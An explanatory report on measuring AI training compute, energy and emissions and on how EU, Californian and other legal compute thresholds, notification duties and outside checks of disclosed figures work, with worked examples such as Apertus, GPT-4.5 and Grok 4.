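The server factor is 1.82, based on Nvidia's DGX H100, a server that draws up to 10.2 kilowatts. Its eight chips are rated at 700 watts each, or 5.6 kilowatts in total, and 10.2 divided by 5.6 is 1.82. The remaining power goes to processors, memory, fans, network cards and other parts. Epoch AI checked the factor against the other hardware in its database and found an average of 1.79. Epoch AI uses a factor of 1 for a model trained on a single chip.

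The facility factor is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy a data center consumes divided by the energy that reaches its computing equipment. Cooling accounts for much of the difference. Epoch AI uses 1.08 for 2025, based on Google's disclosures, and higher values for earlier years. Multiplying chip power by the two factors nearly doubles it, so a 700-watt H100 accounts for about 1,380 watts at the facility.

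For Apertus, CSCS capped each module at 660 watts. The formula gives 4,096 × 660 × 1.82 × 1.08, or 5.3 megawatts. This is peak power, which an operator needs to know when arranging a grid connection. Multiplying it by the length of the run gives an upper estimate of energy use, since equipment doesn't draw its maximum all the time.

There is no published meter reading to compare it with. The 5 GWh often quoted for Apertus is an estimate that assumes 560 watts per module.

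| Chip-hours | Power per chip | What it covers | Energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 million, recorded | 560 watts | Modules | 3.4 GWh |
| 8.8 million, 90-day plan | 560 watts | Modules | 5.0 GWh |
| 8.8 million, 90-day plan | 1,297 watts | Whole facility, by Epoch AI's formula | 11.5 GWh |

The published 5 GWh therefore comes from the 90-day plan, not the 6 million recorded hours. Dividing 5 GWh by 6 million hours gives 833 watts per module, well above the cap. Yet *Apertus 1.5* describes the method as multiplying measured hours by 560 watts, which would give 3.4 GWh.

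Epoch AI's formula gives 2.3 times the published estimate for the same 90 days. This is probably too high, because the GH200 module already includes the host processor, which the 1.82 counts a second time. The published estimate is certainly too low for the facility, because it leaves out cooling and all server parts other than the modules, such as the network cards. A facility factor of 1.08 would raise it to 5.4 GWh, which still excludes those server parts.

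The 560-watt figure may also be wrong. Coles and colleagues report that power, rather than heat, usually limited the chips' speed, which suggests that the chips drew close to 660 watts while calculating. An average of 560 is plausible if it includes pauses, but only a meter reading could show whether it is right.

Assumptions about power can also distort the hours. *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video generation, starts from 665,000 H100-hours reported for one video model and converts them to 465 megawatt-hours, assuming each GPU draws its full 700 watts. It then converts the energy back into hours at 80% of that power, which gives about 831,000 modelled hours, 25% more than the published count. Keeping hours and watts on separate lines of the account prevents this error.

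### Emissions

Emissions are the electricity used multiplied by the carbon intensity of the supply. At a world average of 0.445 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour, 5 GWh would cause about 2,200 tonnes. CSCS runs on hydropower, so the real figure should be far lower, but *Apertus* gives no number. An account should record energy and carbon intensity separately, because the same run elsewhere could use the same energy but cause very different emissions.

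Emissions from making the hardware should be divided among all the jobs a chip will ever run. One reasonable way is to multiply the emissions from making one chip by the number of chip lifetimes the run uses. If a GH200 works continuously for five years, 6 million chip-hours use up the equivalent of 137 chips. The calculation still lacks a figure for the emissions per GH200. For H100s, *Measured from the feed* adds the footprint of the bare board to an eighth of the host server's, because eight chips share one server. A GH200 server holds four chips and has a different design, so using the H100 value would be a guess.

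### What the EU asks developers to record

Developers that sign the EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI agree to complete a *Model Documentation Form*, which covers more than a FLOP count. The European Commission's AI Office can request all of the following items, while national authorities get less detail on some of them.

| Field | AI Office | National authorities |
|---|---|---|
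| Training time | Days elapsed and chip-days for each type of chip, to one significant figure | A range, such as 1–3 months |
| Training compute | FLOP, to two significant figures | Order of magnitude |
| Energy for training | Megawatt-hours, to two significant figures | The same |
| Methods for compute and energy | Description | The same |

Developers may estimate energy from the computing resources they used. They can enter "N/A" only if a cloud or hardware provider has withheld critical information, and they must then state what kind of information they lack. According to AKD's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a law firm's summary, signatories must also keep old versions of the form until ten years after the model's release.

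The AI Office can calculate the average number of chips by dividing chip-days by days elapsed, although the form has no field for it. The result may be rough, because chip-days can be rounded to one significant figure, so 150,000 can appear as 200,000. The form also has no fields for memory, network, storage, facility overhead or emissions. It doesn't specify whether energy covers the chips alone or the whole facility, which can change the figure by a factor of two. A reader could find out only from the description of the method.

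None of these fields is meant for the public or for companies that build on the model, and the authorities must keep what they receive confidential, so outsiders cannot count how many signatories fill them in properly. The Swiss team published its Code of Practice document for Apertus 1.5, which the Code does not require.

### What public model pages reveal

Voluntary disclosure is rare. *Hugging Carbon* (Wang, Ming and colleagues, 2026) examined Hugging Face, the largest public library of AI models. Of more than two million model pages, 2,422 (under 0.2%) had an entry for carbon emissions, and fewer than 200 gave further details of energy or emissions in their descriptions. The percentage somewhat overstates the lack of disclosure, because many pages hold copies or converted versions that involved no new training.

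Popular models are better documented. Among pages with more than 5,000 downloads, about 11% gave enough information, such as chip type and chip-hours, to calculate emissions in more than one way. Almost half gave little beyond the number of parameters, or nothing useful.

Wang and colleagues chose their method based on the information available on each model's page. For well-documented models, they multiplied chip-hours by power and by the carbon intensity of the local grid. For partly documented ones, they started from the operation count and filled the gaps with typical values from the first group. For the rest, they estimated emissions from the number of parameters or used the average for similar models. They estimated total emissions for 5,227 popular models at 60,000 tonnes, plus or minus 24,000, excluding hardware manufacturing and research that didn't lead to a released model.

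To test the method, they compared its results with the emissions that developers had disclosed for 292 models. The median error was 32%. About 74% of estimates were within a factor of two of the disclosed value, and 82% within a factor of three. For Llama 3.1 405B the estimate was 8,176 tonnes against a disclosed 8,930, but for Llama 3 70B it was 1,010 against 1,900. These results probably make the method look slightly more accurate than it is, because the team first removed unreliable disclosures and the most extreme errors. A disclosed figure can also be an estimate itself, as the energy figure for Apertus is.

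The calculation from FLOP wrongly assumes that a chip's power falls in proportion to its utilization, so utilization cancels out of the formula. Tests by Fernandez and colleagues showed that chips draw almost as much power when they spend more time waiting. The calculation therefore needs a separate multiplier for lost time, which outsiders seldom know.

The study's summary measure, emissions per unit of compute, should also be read with care. It averages 0.14 tonnes per exaFLOP (10¹⁸ operations) for models other than fine-tuned ones. At that rate, training Llama 3.1 405B would have emitted more than five million tonnes. The study's own estimate for that model works out to about 0.2 tonnes per 10²¹ operations, so the printed unit appears to be a thousand times too small. Even with the unit corrected, the average would give about 940 tonnes for Apertus 70B, without accounting for the effect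 of hydropower. Such averages are better suited to estimating totals over thousands of models than to claims about a single model.

### Who needs the full account

CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes compute as a business resource, a large consumer of energy and a rough proxy for a model's capabilities. Treating compute as a business resource or an energy consumer requires the hardware account.

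Reserved chip-hours matter most for cost. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, Apertus 70B would cost $12 million based on its recorded hours and nearly $18 million based on the 90-day plan. Energy planners need the peak power of the whole facility as well as the total energy, so a figure for chips alone is incomplete. For chip supply, the peak number of chips matters as much as the hours. At its largest, Apertus occupied 38% of the GH200s in Alps, and other researchers couldn't use those chips however efficiently the run used them.

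Comparing capabilities requires little more than the first line of the account, the model operations.

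## Comparing the figure with a legal threshold

Legal thresholds use that first line of the account. At the end of 2026, they range from 10²³ operations in the EU to 10²⁶ in California, New York and South Korea.

| Threshold (FLOP) | Where | Applies from | What it triggers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | EU | 2 August 2025 | Technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data |
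| 10²⁵ | EU | 2 August 2025 | Notification, model evaluations, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity |
| 10²⁶ | California | 1 January 2026 | Transparency reports and incident reporting; large developers must also publish a safety framework |
| 10²⁶ | New York | 1 January 2027 | Duties similar to California's |
| 10²⁶ | South Korea | 22 January 2026 | Risk assessment, mitigation and incident monitoring, if the system meets further criteria |

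The 10²³ threshold is only indicative. The European Commission presumes that a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. A model that only transcribes speech could use 10²⁴ FLOP and still not count as general-purpose, because its task is too narrow. A model trained with less compute than the threshold could qualify if it were unusually versatile.

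Some duties under California's law also depend on the developer's revenue. They apply only to companies that, together with their affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous year, according to Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI safety act*.

Two American rules with a threshold of 10²⁶ operations no longer apply. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report models above that threshold, until President Trump revoked it in January 2025. Another rule, issued that same month, restricted exporting the weights of closed models above the threshold, but the Commerce Department dropped it in May 2025.

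### The EU threshold since August 2026

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, adds that the Commission can evaluate models and restrict access to them. The Commission has started by asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about recent safety incidents, as Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

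The Commission does not appear to have changed the threshold since then. The AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, still gave 10²⁵ in late November. The Commission still had its July 2025 guidelines on its website in late August. The law firm Mayer Brown dates guidelines on general-purpose models to April and July 2026, but this looks like an error because the firm describes the 2025 rules.

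Pressure to change the threshold has been building for more than a year. MLex reported in 2025 that France and Germany wanted a higher one, to ease the burden on their companies. In April 2026, Bertuzzi expected tens of models to pass 10²⁵ within months (*AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*). The Commission had listed a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), but had not committed to a new number. It can change the number through a delegated act, without a new law, so a developer should check the threshold again before each large run.

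### Estimating and notifying

A developer has to estimate its cumulative training compute before the main pretraining run begins. The European Commission reasons that developers plan and reserve their chips in advance, so they can know by then whether they will pass the threshold. The estimate has to include later work, such as planned reinforcement learning.

If the estimate is above 10²⁵, the developer must notify the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most. If it is below, the developer must keep tracking the model's compute for the rest of its life. Once pretraining starts, everything the developer does to the model counts as work on the same model, even after release. A model can therefore pass the threshold long after release, and the developer must then notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model has passed it or will do so.

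The notification gives the compute to two significant figures and describes how the developer estimated it, including any approximations. Developers may use any method that, in their best judgement, gives a result accurate to within 30%. They must document their assumptions and the uncertainty.

The 30% margin is a share of the reported estimate, so a report of 1.0 × 10²⁵ is acceptable if the true figure lies between 7 × 10²⁴ and 1.3 × 10²⁵. For any report between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵, the true figure could be on the other side of the 10²⁵ threshold. The margin allows for honest errors, but it doesn't raise the threshold to 1.3 × 10²⁵. A developer that deliberately reports the bottom of its range is not using its best judgement.

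A model that passes the threshold is presumed to match the capabilities of the most advanced models. The developer can contest this when it notifies the European Commission, but it carries the burden of proof. The Commission expects benchmark results, or forecasts if training hasn't finished, and advises developers to add details such as the model's size, data and training techniques. It also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold, so a developer has a better case if its model is just above the threshold than if it is at ten times that level.

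Safeguards do not help a developer rebut the presumption. The Commission considers that a model with strong mitigations still poses systemic risk, which the developer must keep assessing. The developer's duties continue while it contests the presumption and end only when the Commission tells it that the argument has succeeded.

A developer that fails to notify the Commission when required can be fined, and the Commission can designate its model as a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models, so a low count doesn't guarantee lighter rules.

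### One run, five figures

Suppose a company trains a mixture-of-experts model on 36 trillion tokens. The model has 800 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for each token. The company could arrive at any of these figures:

| Method | FLOP | Above 10²⁵? | Do the EU rules allow it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6ND with active parameters | 8.6 × 10²⁴ | No | Yes, if no other work counts |
| The same, plus full recomputation | 1.15 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes, but they don't require it |
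| Chip-hours, assuming 50% utilization when the chips achieved 35% | 1.2 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Only as an honest forecast |
| 6ND with total parameters | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | Yes | No |
| 6ND with active parameters, plus 2 × 10²⁴ for reinforcement learning and private synthetic data | 1.06 × 10²⁵ | Yes | Yes, and they require the addition |

The first figure is a fair estimate of pretraining compute alone, but it leaves out part of the attention computation. Adding 16% would take the model past the threshold, so the company needs a layer-by-layer count before it relies on being below 10²⁵ FLOP.

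Recomputation is optional under the Commission's rules, so the company should compare the total without it.

The figure based on 50% utilization is exactly at the edge of the margin, since 70% of 1.234 × 10²⁵ is 8.64 × 10²⁴. The company might have good reason to expect 50% before training, but once it has measured 35%, it can no longer call the higher figure its best judgement.

The opposite mistake would fall outside the margin. If the company assumed 35% and the chips achieved 50%, the true figure would be 43% above the reported one. Because the margin is a percentage of the reported figure, it allows overestimates by a larger factor than underestimates. This suits a safety rule, because an underestimate could leave a model unexamined.

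Using total parameters makes the count 20 times too high and would put the model above California's threshold as well as the EU's. The Commission's formula uses total parameters only for dense models.

The last row determines the result. The company has to count reinforcement learning because it updates the model directly, and it also has to count the compute used to generate training data that the public can't access. If the company planned this work from the start, it should have notified the Commission before pretraining, when the model had used no compute.

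The total exceeds the threshold by 6.4 × 10²³ FLOP, about a third of the added work. If the company had used that much compute to generate synthetic data and then published the data, it could leave that compute out of the total, which would then no longer exceed 10²⁵ FLOP, even though the model would be the same.

### Near the threshold and far from it

These choices would not change the classification of most models. Llama 3.1 405B took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Full recomputation would raise that to 5.1 × 10²⁵, and the same utilization mistake would raise it to 5.4 × 10²⁵. Both figures are still above the EU threshold and below California's. The estimate in *EngGPT2* could likewise have been too low by a factor of 100 without the true figure reaching 10²⁵.

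Recomputation and the utilization mistake together multiply a count by about 1.9. A developer can therefore usually rely on a quick estimate if it covers all the work that counts and is less than half the threshold or more than twice it. If the estimate falls between those levels, the developer needs a detailed count, a measured utilization and a decision on whether to include each activity that might count. DeepSeek-V4-Pro falls in this range, at 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the simple formula.

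Two choices can change the figure much more. Using total instead of active parameters raised the invented run's figure twentyfold, and including a distillation teacher can multiply a small model's figure by several hundred. A developer should settle both choices before deciding that its model is far from the threshold.

Precision no longer matters much for the largest developers at the 10²⁵ threshold, because their models are well past it. The burden of measuring compute precisely falls mainly on companies somewhat behind the frontier, whose newest models are now reaching the threshold. Raising it to 10²⁶ would relieve those companies for a time, but the same difficulty would arise with larger models. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, reports that Erben and colleagues recommended a 10²⁶ threshold with regular reviews.

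### When someone else modifies the model

The threshold is different for a company that modifies another developer's model. The European Commission treats that company as the provider of the modified model, with its own legal duties, if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. The Commission uses this threshold as an indicative test of whether the model has changed significantly.

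Suppose one company released the invented model after pretraining, at 8.64 × 10²⁴ FLOP, and an unrelated company then used 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for reinforcement learning. The second company would fall below the rule's threshold, which is a third of the original compute, or 2.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The first company wouldn't count the second's work. Under these indicative rules, neither would have to notify the Commission, although a single company doing all the work would. The Commission could still designate the model because of its capabilities, and it promises to assess each case individually. If the second company had worked on behalf of the first, the first would have to count all the compute.

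If the modifying company can neither find out nor estimate the original model's training compute, the Commission replaces that figure with a fixed threshold. The limit is then a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model poses systemic risk, and a third of 10²³ FLOP if it doesn't. For the invented model, this would lower the limit from 2.9 × 10²⁴ to 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, a factor of 86. A company that plans to modify a large model therefore has good reason to ask for its training compute, or at least for the number of active parameters and training tokens.

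A modifier that exceeds the limit has to document only its own changes and data. If the original model poses systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and take on all the duties of that category. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes such cases as exceptional. They may become more common, since Cursor has reported using more compute for post-training than for pretraining the base model. Post-training on that scale would easily exceed the limit if the base model came from another company.

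### Whether the missing hardware should count

None of these thresholds counts memory, network equipment, spare chips or time spent waiting. That is the right choice for a rule about capability, because chips that sit idle during training don't affect what the model can do. A threshold in chip-hours would put stricter rules on the less efficient of two teams that had built the same model.

There is also a reasonable argument for regulating hardware, because a developer's chips determine what it could train next, and outsiders can observe a data center more easily than a count of operations. The 2023 American order had a separate hardware threshold, which according to Ansari covered clusters with a capacity above 10²⁰ operations per second and network connections faster than 100 gigabits per second.

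That capacity corresponds to about 100,000 H100s at their 16-bit peak. At 40% utilization, such a cluster would perform 10²⁵ operations in three days and 10²⁶ in a month. A government might well want to know about it before any training starts. But what the owner is able to do is separate from what a finished model can do, so the two need separate thresholds. Adding idle chips or memory to a model's training compute would make the number less useful for assessing either one.

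Leaving computation out of the count is a more serious gap than leaving out hardware. The first step toward making the threshold track capability more closely would be to count the compute used to train the teachers of distilled models, which the Commission leaves out.

### Is compute the right trigger?

The best-known critic of compute thresholds is Sara Hooker, who led the research lab of the AI company Cohere when she published *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argues that the relationship between compute and capability is uncertain and keeps changing, because better data and training methods let small models overtake older, larger ones. For example, she cites Llama 3 8B, which outperformed Falcon 180B. By the 6ND formula, training the smaller model took about a fifth as much compute. Hooker would replace fixed thresholds with ones that adjust to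 the models released each year, and combine compute with other measures of risk. Cohere's lab made the same argument to policymakers. Cohere develops models, so it also has a commercial interest in how governments regulate them.

Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, acknowledged to Pinsent Masons that large numbers of models were probably above the threshold, while DeepSeek had shown that a developer could reach frontier capabilities with less compute. Raising the threshold would remove many unremarkable models from the category, but it would also leave DeepSeek-V3, whose training compute is a third of the present threshold, even further below it. California's lawmakers faced the same difficulty and wrote into their law, as reproduced in ETO AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), that models behind the frontier might also pose catastrophic risks in future and need further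 legislation.

Heim and Koessler defend compute only as a first filter. They accept that it is a crude proxy for risk, and want a developer's obligations to depend on the closer examination that follows. A capability test can't serve as the first filter, because there is nothing to test until the model has been at least partly trained. Compute can be estimated before then with little effort.

The defenders are more convincing on this point. Hooker's examples show that a low compute count is weak evidence of safety, but they give less reason to stop examining models with a high count. The EU's system is close to what Heim and Koessler recommend, because developers can contest the presumption and the Commission can designate models below the threshold. The power to designate is the system's weak spot, because it needs workable criteria for judging capability. LexisNexis reports that the Commission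 gave those criteria low priority for 2026. Until they exist, the Commission will rely on the compute figure more than even its defenders want.

The law already lets the Commission consider alternatives to compute when it designates a model, including benchmark results, the number of users and the kinds of input and output the model handles. Revenue, which California uses, is easy to check but describes the company rather than the model.

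Another possible measure is perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text. Using it would address Hooker's main complaint, since a model that learned more from the same compute would have lower perplexity.

But a limit on perplexity could push companies toward more reinforcement learning, which can improve a model's abilities without making it better at predicting text. An operation count includes reinforcement learning. Measuring perplexity would also require a standard text and a common way of dividing it into tokens, and before training, a developer could only forecast the score. Perplexity might work as an additional test of a finished model, but a regulator that wants notice before training begins would still have to ask how much compute the developer plans to use.

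## Estimating and checking someone else's figure

A regulator can ask a developer for its training compute, but everyone else has to work from whatever the developer publishes. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33 models that probably took at least 10²⁵ FLOP and 22 more that it couldn't rule out. It cited a direct announcement by the developer for only one of the 33, Inflection-2.

### Epoch AI's order of methods

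Epoch AI records a developer's own compute figure if there is one. If not, it prefers to count operations from the model and its data, and its second choice is the hardware formula. It infers compute from benchmark scores when little else is available.

Estimators often have to fill gaps. If a paper from Google doesn't name the chips, Epoch AI may assume the generation of TPUs that Google was using that year. For Mistral Large, it divided the known cost of training by a rental price for chips. It also sometimes overrides a calculated figure. The developer of Inflection-2.5 reported using 40% of GPT-4's compute, which would be 8.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Epoch AI recorded 10²⁵ instead, because Inflection-2.5 outperformed Inflection-2, which had used that much. This guess is reasonable, but it moved the model from below the EU threshold to exactly on it.

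Epoch AI grades the entries in its database by how far off they might be. Each grade stands for a 90% confidence interval, so about one true value in ten should fall outside its interval. The last column shows how high an estimate must be for its whole interval to lie above 10²⁵.

| Grade | True value lies within | What earns the grade | Estimate needed to clear 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | A factor of 3 | The developer reports everything needed, or leaves out only a detail with a narrow range, such as utilization | 3 × 10²⁵ |
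| Likely | A factor of 10 | Further details are ambiguous | 10²⁶ |
| Speculative | A factor of 31 | Key inputs, such as training time and hardware, are mostly guesses | 3.1 × 10²⁶ |

The estimate for MedBERT, a medical language model, gets the middle grade because two details are missing. Its developers said they trained it for a week on one V100, but not which number format they used or whether they used the chip's fast matrix units. Those details could change the result by a factor of four. Epoch AI's example of a speculative estimate is the one for GPT-4, which relied on secondhand reports about the hardware and training time.

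The grade applies to the most uncertain of three values: compute, parameter count and dataset size. A model with well-documented compute can therefore get a low grade if its dataset size is unknown.

The top grade, Confident, may also be too generous when utilization is missing. Epoch AI reasons that a guess can't be far wrong because language models typically run at 30–50% utilization, but Reflection AI's Beam averaged about 13% over all its chip-hours. Assuming 40% for that run would overestimate its compute by a factor of about three, which is the limit of the grade.

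### A worked estimate: GPT-4.5

OpenAI hasn't published the training compute of GPT-4.5, a language model it released in early 2025. Epoch AI had better evidence about the hardware than about the model, so it estimated the cost of the training run from the number of chips and the length of the run. The same inputs can give a FLOP estimate.

1. **Chips.** Epoch AI put the cluster at 40,000 to 100,000 H100s, based on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Goodyear, Arizona, and another organisation's estimate. The geometric midpoint is about 63,000.
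2. **Time.** Training probably began in May 2024 and ended in September. Epoch AI's range is 90 to 165 days, with a midpoint of 122.
3. **Chip-hours.** 63,000 chips running for 122 days give about 185 million chip-hours.
4. **Maximum operations.** At the H100's 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s, the chips could have performed 6.6 × 10²⁶ operations in that time.
5. **Utilization.** Epoch AI's usual range of 30–50% has a midpoint of 39%, which gives 2.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

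Epoch AI treats its ranges for chip count and training time as 10th to 90th percentile ranges. If the utilization range covers the same percentiles and the three errors are independent, the 80% range for total compute is about 1.4 × 10²⁶ to 4.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

The number of chips accounts for 57% of that uncertainty, measured as variance on a logarithmic scale. Its range spans a factor of 2.5, compared with 1.8 for time and 1.7 for utilization. That ranking assumes that utilization was between 30% and 50%. Denain and Wu assumed 15–35% for pretraining at MiniMax and Z.ai. If the range for GPT-4.5 were 15–50%, utilization would become the largest source of uncertainty, and the central estimate would fall to 1.8 × 10²⁶.

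The estimate also assumes that one cluster did all the training and ran nothing else. OpenAI reportedly used several data centers, so the count may leave out chips at other sites. On the other hand, part of the Goodyear cluster may have been running other jobs.

A developer's total computing capacity can set an upper limit on guesses like these. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) describes estimates of that capacity for five leading developers. A company with the equivalent of 500,000 H100s could perform at most about 1.5 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days at 40% utilization, and only if it stopped all its other research and its services to customers.

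### Inferring compute from benchmark scores

Models trained with more compute tend to score higher on benchmarks, so an estimator can infer a closed model's compute from its scores. Epoch AI collects the scores of models with known compute, fits an S-shaped curve of score against compute for each benchmark, and reads off the compute that matches the closed model's score. Its estimate is the median of these values across the available benchmarks.

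In a simplified example, a model's benchmark score is C / (C + 10²⁵), where C is its training compute in FLOP. A score of 50% implies 10²⁵ FLOP, and one more percentage point raises the estimate by 4%. A score of 95% implies 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and one more point raises the estimate by 26%. The method is therefore less precise for models that have nearly mastered a benchmark than for those with mid-range scores, and the former are often the models that matter most to regulators.

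Epoch AI tested the method by leaving out models with known compute and estimating them from the rest.

| Model left out | Known compute (FLOP) | Inferred compute (FLOP) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V2 | 1.0 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 times too high |
| Qwen2 | 3.0 × 10²⁴ | 3.4 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 times too high |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10²⁴ | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | 1.9 times too high |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 2.6 × 10²⁵ | 1.5 times too low |

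The average error, including a further test that left out the whole Llama 3 family, was a factor of 2.2. That is good enough to tell a model of 10²⁴ FLOP from one of 10²⁶, but it would have put Qwen2.5 72B on the wrong side of the EU threshold.

For GPT-4.5, the benchmark method gave 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a quarter of the hardware estimate above. The two results fall on opposite sides of California's 10²⁶ threshold, and neither could settle a legal dispute. Better training methods can't explain the difference, because a model that gets more out of its compute scores higher on benchmarks, which would make the benchmark estimate too high. The hardware evidence seems stronger because the benchmark method had to extrapolate beyond most of the models with known compute.

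Epoch AI doesn't use the method for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) shows how large the error could be. It estimates that new post-training techniques let a developer cut pretraining compute roughly tenfold without losing performance. In its example, a model that would have needed $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training needs only $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training. GPT-5 outperformed GPT-4.5 on many tasks, so curves based on older models would give it a higher compute estimate than GPT-4.5, but Epoch AI thinks it took less compute to train.

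Researchers can't use compute figures inferred from benchmarks to study how compute affects benchmarks, because the reasoning would be circular. Suppose a model used 10²⁵ FLOP but scored 80% on the simplified benchmark because it had unusually good data. The curve would assign it 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, placing it exactly on the curve. Including this point in a study would make the relationship look tighter than it is and hide the effect of the better data. Epoch AI records the estimation method for each model so that researchers can filter these figures out.

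The same problem affects regulation. If an official inferred a model's compute from its scores and then cited that estimate as evidence of the model's capabilities, the only real evidence would be the scores.

### Checking a disclosed figure

When a developer does publish a figure, a reader can check it in four steps:

1. Recompute 6ND with active parameters and all the tokens the model trained on, including repeats.
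2. Divide the reported operations by the most that the chips could have performed in the reported chip-hours. The result is the implied utilization.
3. If that falls outside roughly 20–60%, look for an explanation.
4. List the training phases that the figure should cover and check that both the operations and the hours include them.

Several mistakes and omissions leave recognisable signs.

| Implied utilization | Possible explanations |
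|---|---|
| Above 100% | The developer used total instead of active parameters, or left out most of the chip-hours |
| 60–100% | An 8-bit run compared with the 16-bit peak; recomputation included in the operations; hours missing for some phases or sites |
| Below 20% | A sparse or 8-bit peak used for 16-bit training; hours that include failures, experiments or other phases; a genuinely inefficient run |

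A value inside the range doesn't prove the figure is right, since two errors can cancel out. A low value is weaker evidence of a mistake than a high one, because several well-documented runs fell below 20%.

Suppose a company reports 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for a model with 50 billion active parameters and 20 trillion training tokens. The first step gives the same number, so the arithmetic is correct. The company also reports 12 million H100-hours, which would allow 4.3 × 10²⁵ operations at the chips' 16-bit peak, so the implied utilization is only 14%.

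The reader asks for a breakdown and learns that pretraining took 5.5 million of those hours, which puts its utilization at a normal 31%. The other 6.5 million went to reinforcement learning and private synthetic data, which the company left out of its reported total. If the chips ran at 10% of their peak during those two phases, the total for all the work is 8.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 20%, it is 1.06 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU threshold. Recomputing 6ND could not have revealed the omission, because the company's token count left out the same phases.

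The check is less conclusive when both inputs are uncertain. Epoch AI estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, and its database gives about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Together, these figures imply that the chips ran at 57% of their 16-bit peak, which is above Epoch AI's typical range. Training in 8-bit format could explain this, since the same speed is only 29% of the 8-bit peak. Alternatively, one of the estimates could be wrong, since Epoch AI based both largely on xAI's public statements, which it describes as often vague.

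According to Tom's Hardware, Musk wrote that pretraining xAI's Grok 3 had used ten times as much compute as Grok 2. Epoch AI estimates 3.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Grok 2 and 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3, which is about 15 times as much. Musk may have been rounding, or Epoch AI's total for Grok 3 may include work after pretraining.

Erben and colleagues suggest that when an operation count and a hardware estimate disagree, regulators could treat a difference of up to a factor of two as normal and one of more than a factor of ten as evidence that the developer has broken the rules. The tenfold limit is too lenient for models near a threshold. In the example, someone who assumed 40% utilization for all 12 million hours would get 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, less than three times the reported figure. A regulator that waited for a tenfold difference would not have asked about the missing work. Any gap that could change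 a model's legal category is worth asking about, whatever its size.

### The records an auditor needs

An auditor can check more than an outside reader can by asking for the records behind each number. The most useful records cover different parts of the calculation, and other parties can confirm some of them.

| Record | What it helps to check | Who else might confirm it |
|---|---|---|
| Job logs | Which runs took place, when, and for which phase | The cloud provider, for chips and times |
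| Average utilization in each phase | The conversion from hours to operations | Usually nobody |
| Cloud bills | Total chip-hours | The cloud provider |
| Model architecture | Active parameters and attention operations | Anyone, if the model is openly available |
| Token counts and text lengths | The amount of data processed | Usually nobody |
| Electricity readings | Chip-hours, by a separate route | The data center's operator |

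Erben and colleagues would add a diagram of how data moves between training phases, and a formula for each phase that refers to the records. An itemised report would already contain much of this. They would accept cluster-wide averages instead of logs for every chip, because frequent failures on the largest clusters would make per-chip logs unwieldy.

Developers are most protective of the architecture and dataset size, both of which an operation count requires. They may also keep utilization confidential, but Erben and colleagues consider it less sensitive. Regulators therefore have a practical reason to start with chip-hours, and to ask for the architecture and dataset size only if the result is close to a threshold or doesn't make sense.

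Electricity use gives a third, rough estimate of chip-hours. Epoch AI calculated that training Grok 4 took 310 gigawatt-hours. It assumed that the H100s averaged three-quarters of their maximum power, that other computing equipment multiplied the chips' power by 2.03, and that the facility multiplied the total by 1.2. Working backwards with those values gives 242 million chip-hours. Replacing the last two with 1.82 and 1.08, the factors in Epoch AI's database, gives 300 million. Electricity use canks as a check on reported chip-hours only if it was metered. The Apertus team calculated its electricity use from chip-hours, so that figure can't be used to check them.

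All these checks can catch honest mistakes, but a dishonest developer could supply a consistent set of false records. Cloud providers are the most obvious independent source, because they already record chip-hours, chip types, network use and power for billing and maintenance. Ansari judges that these records could be used today. A provider could also total a customer's chip-hours and give a warning at a set fraction of a legal threshold, without seeing the customer's code or data. If the threshold were 10²⁵ operations, which take about 7 million H100-hours at 40% utilization, a warning at half the threshold would come at 3.5 million H100-hours.

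A customer could avoid that warning by splitting its work among several providers. Some developers own their data centers or belong to the same company as their cloud provider, so the company confirming the figures isn't independent of the developer. Erben and colleagues note that about 75% of data centers are outside Europe, where the EU would need other governments to cooperate. They suggest a voluntary version, in which developers ask their providers to confirm the figures.

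Providers may also be able to tell training from other work. Ansari cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power use and network traffic. Nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their training.

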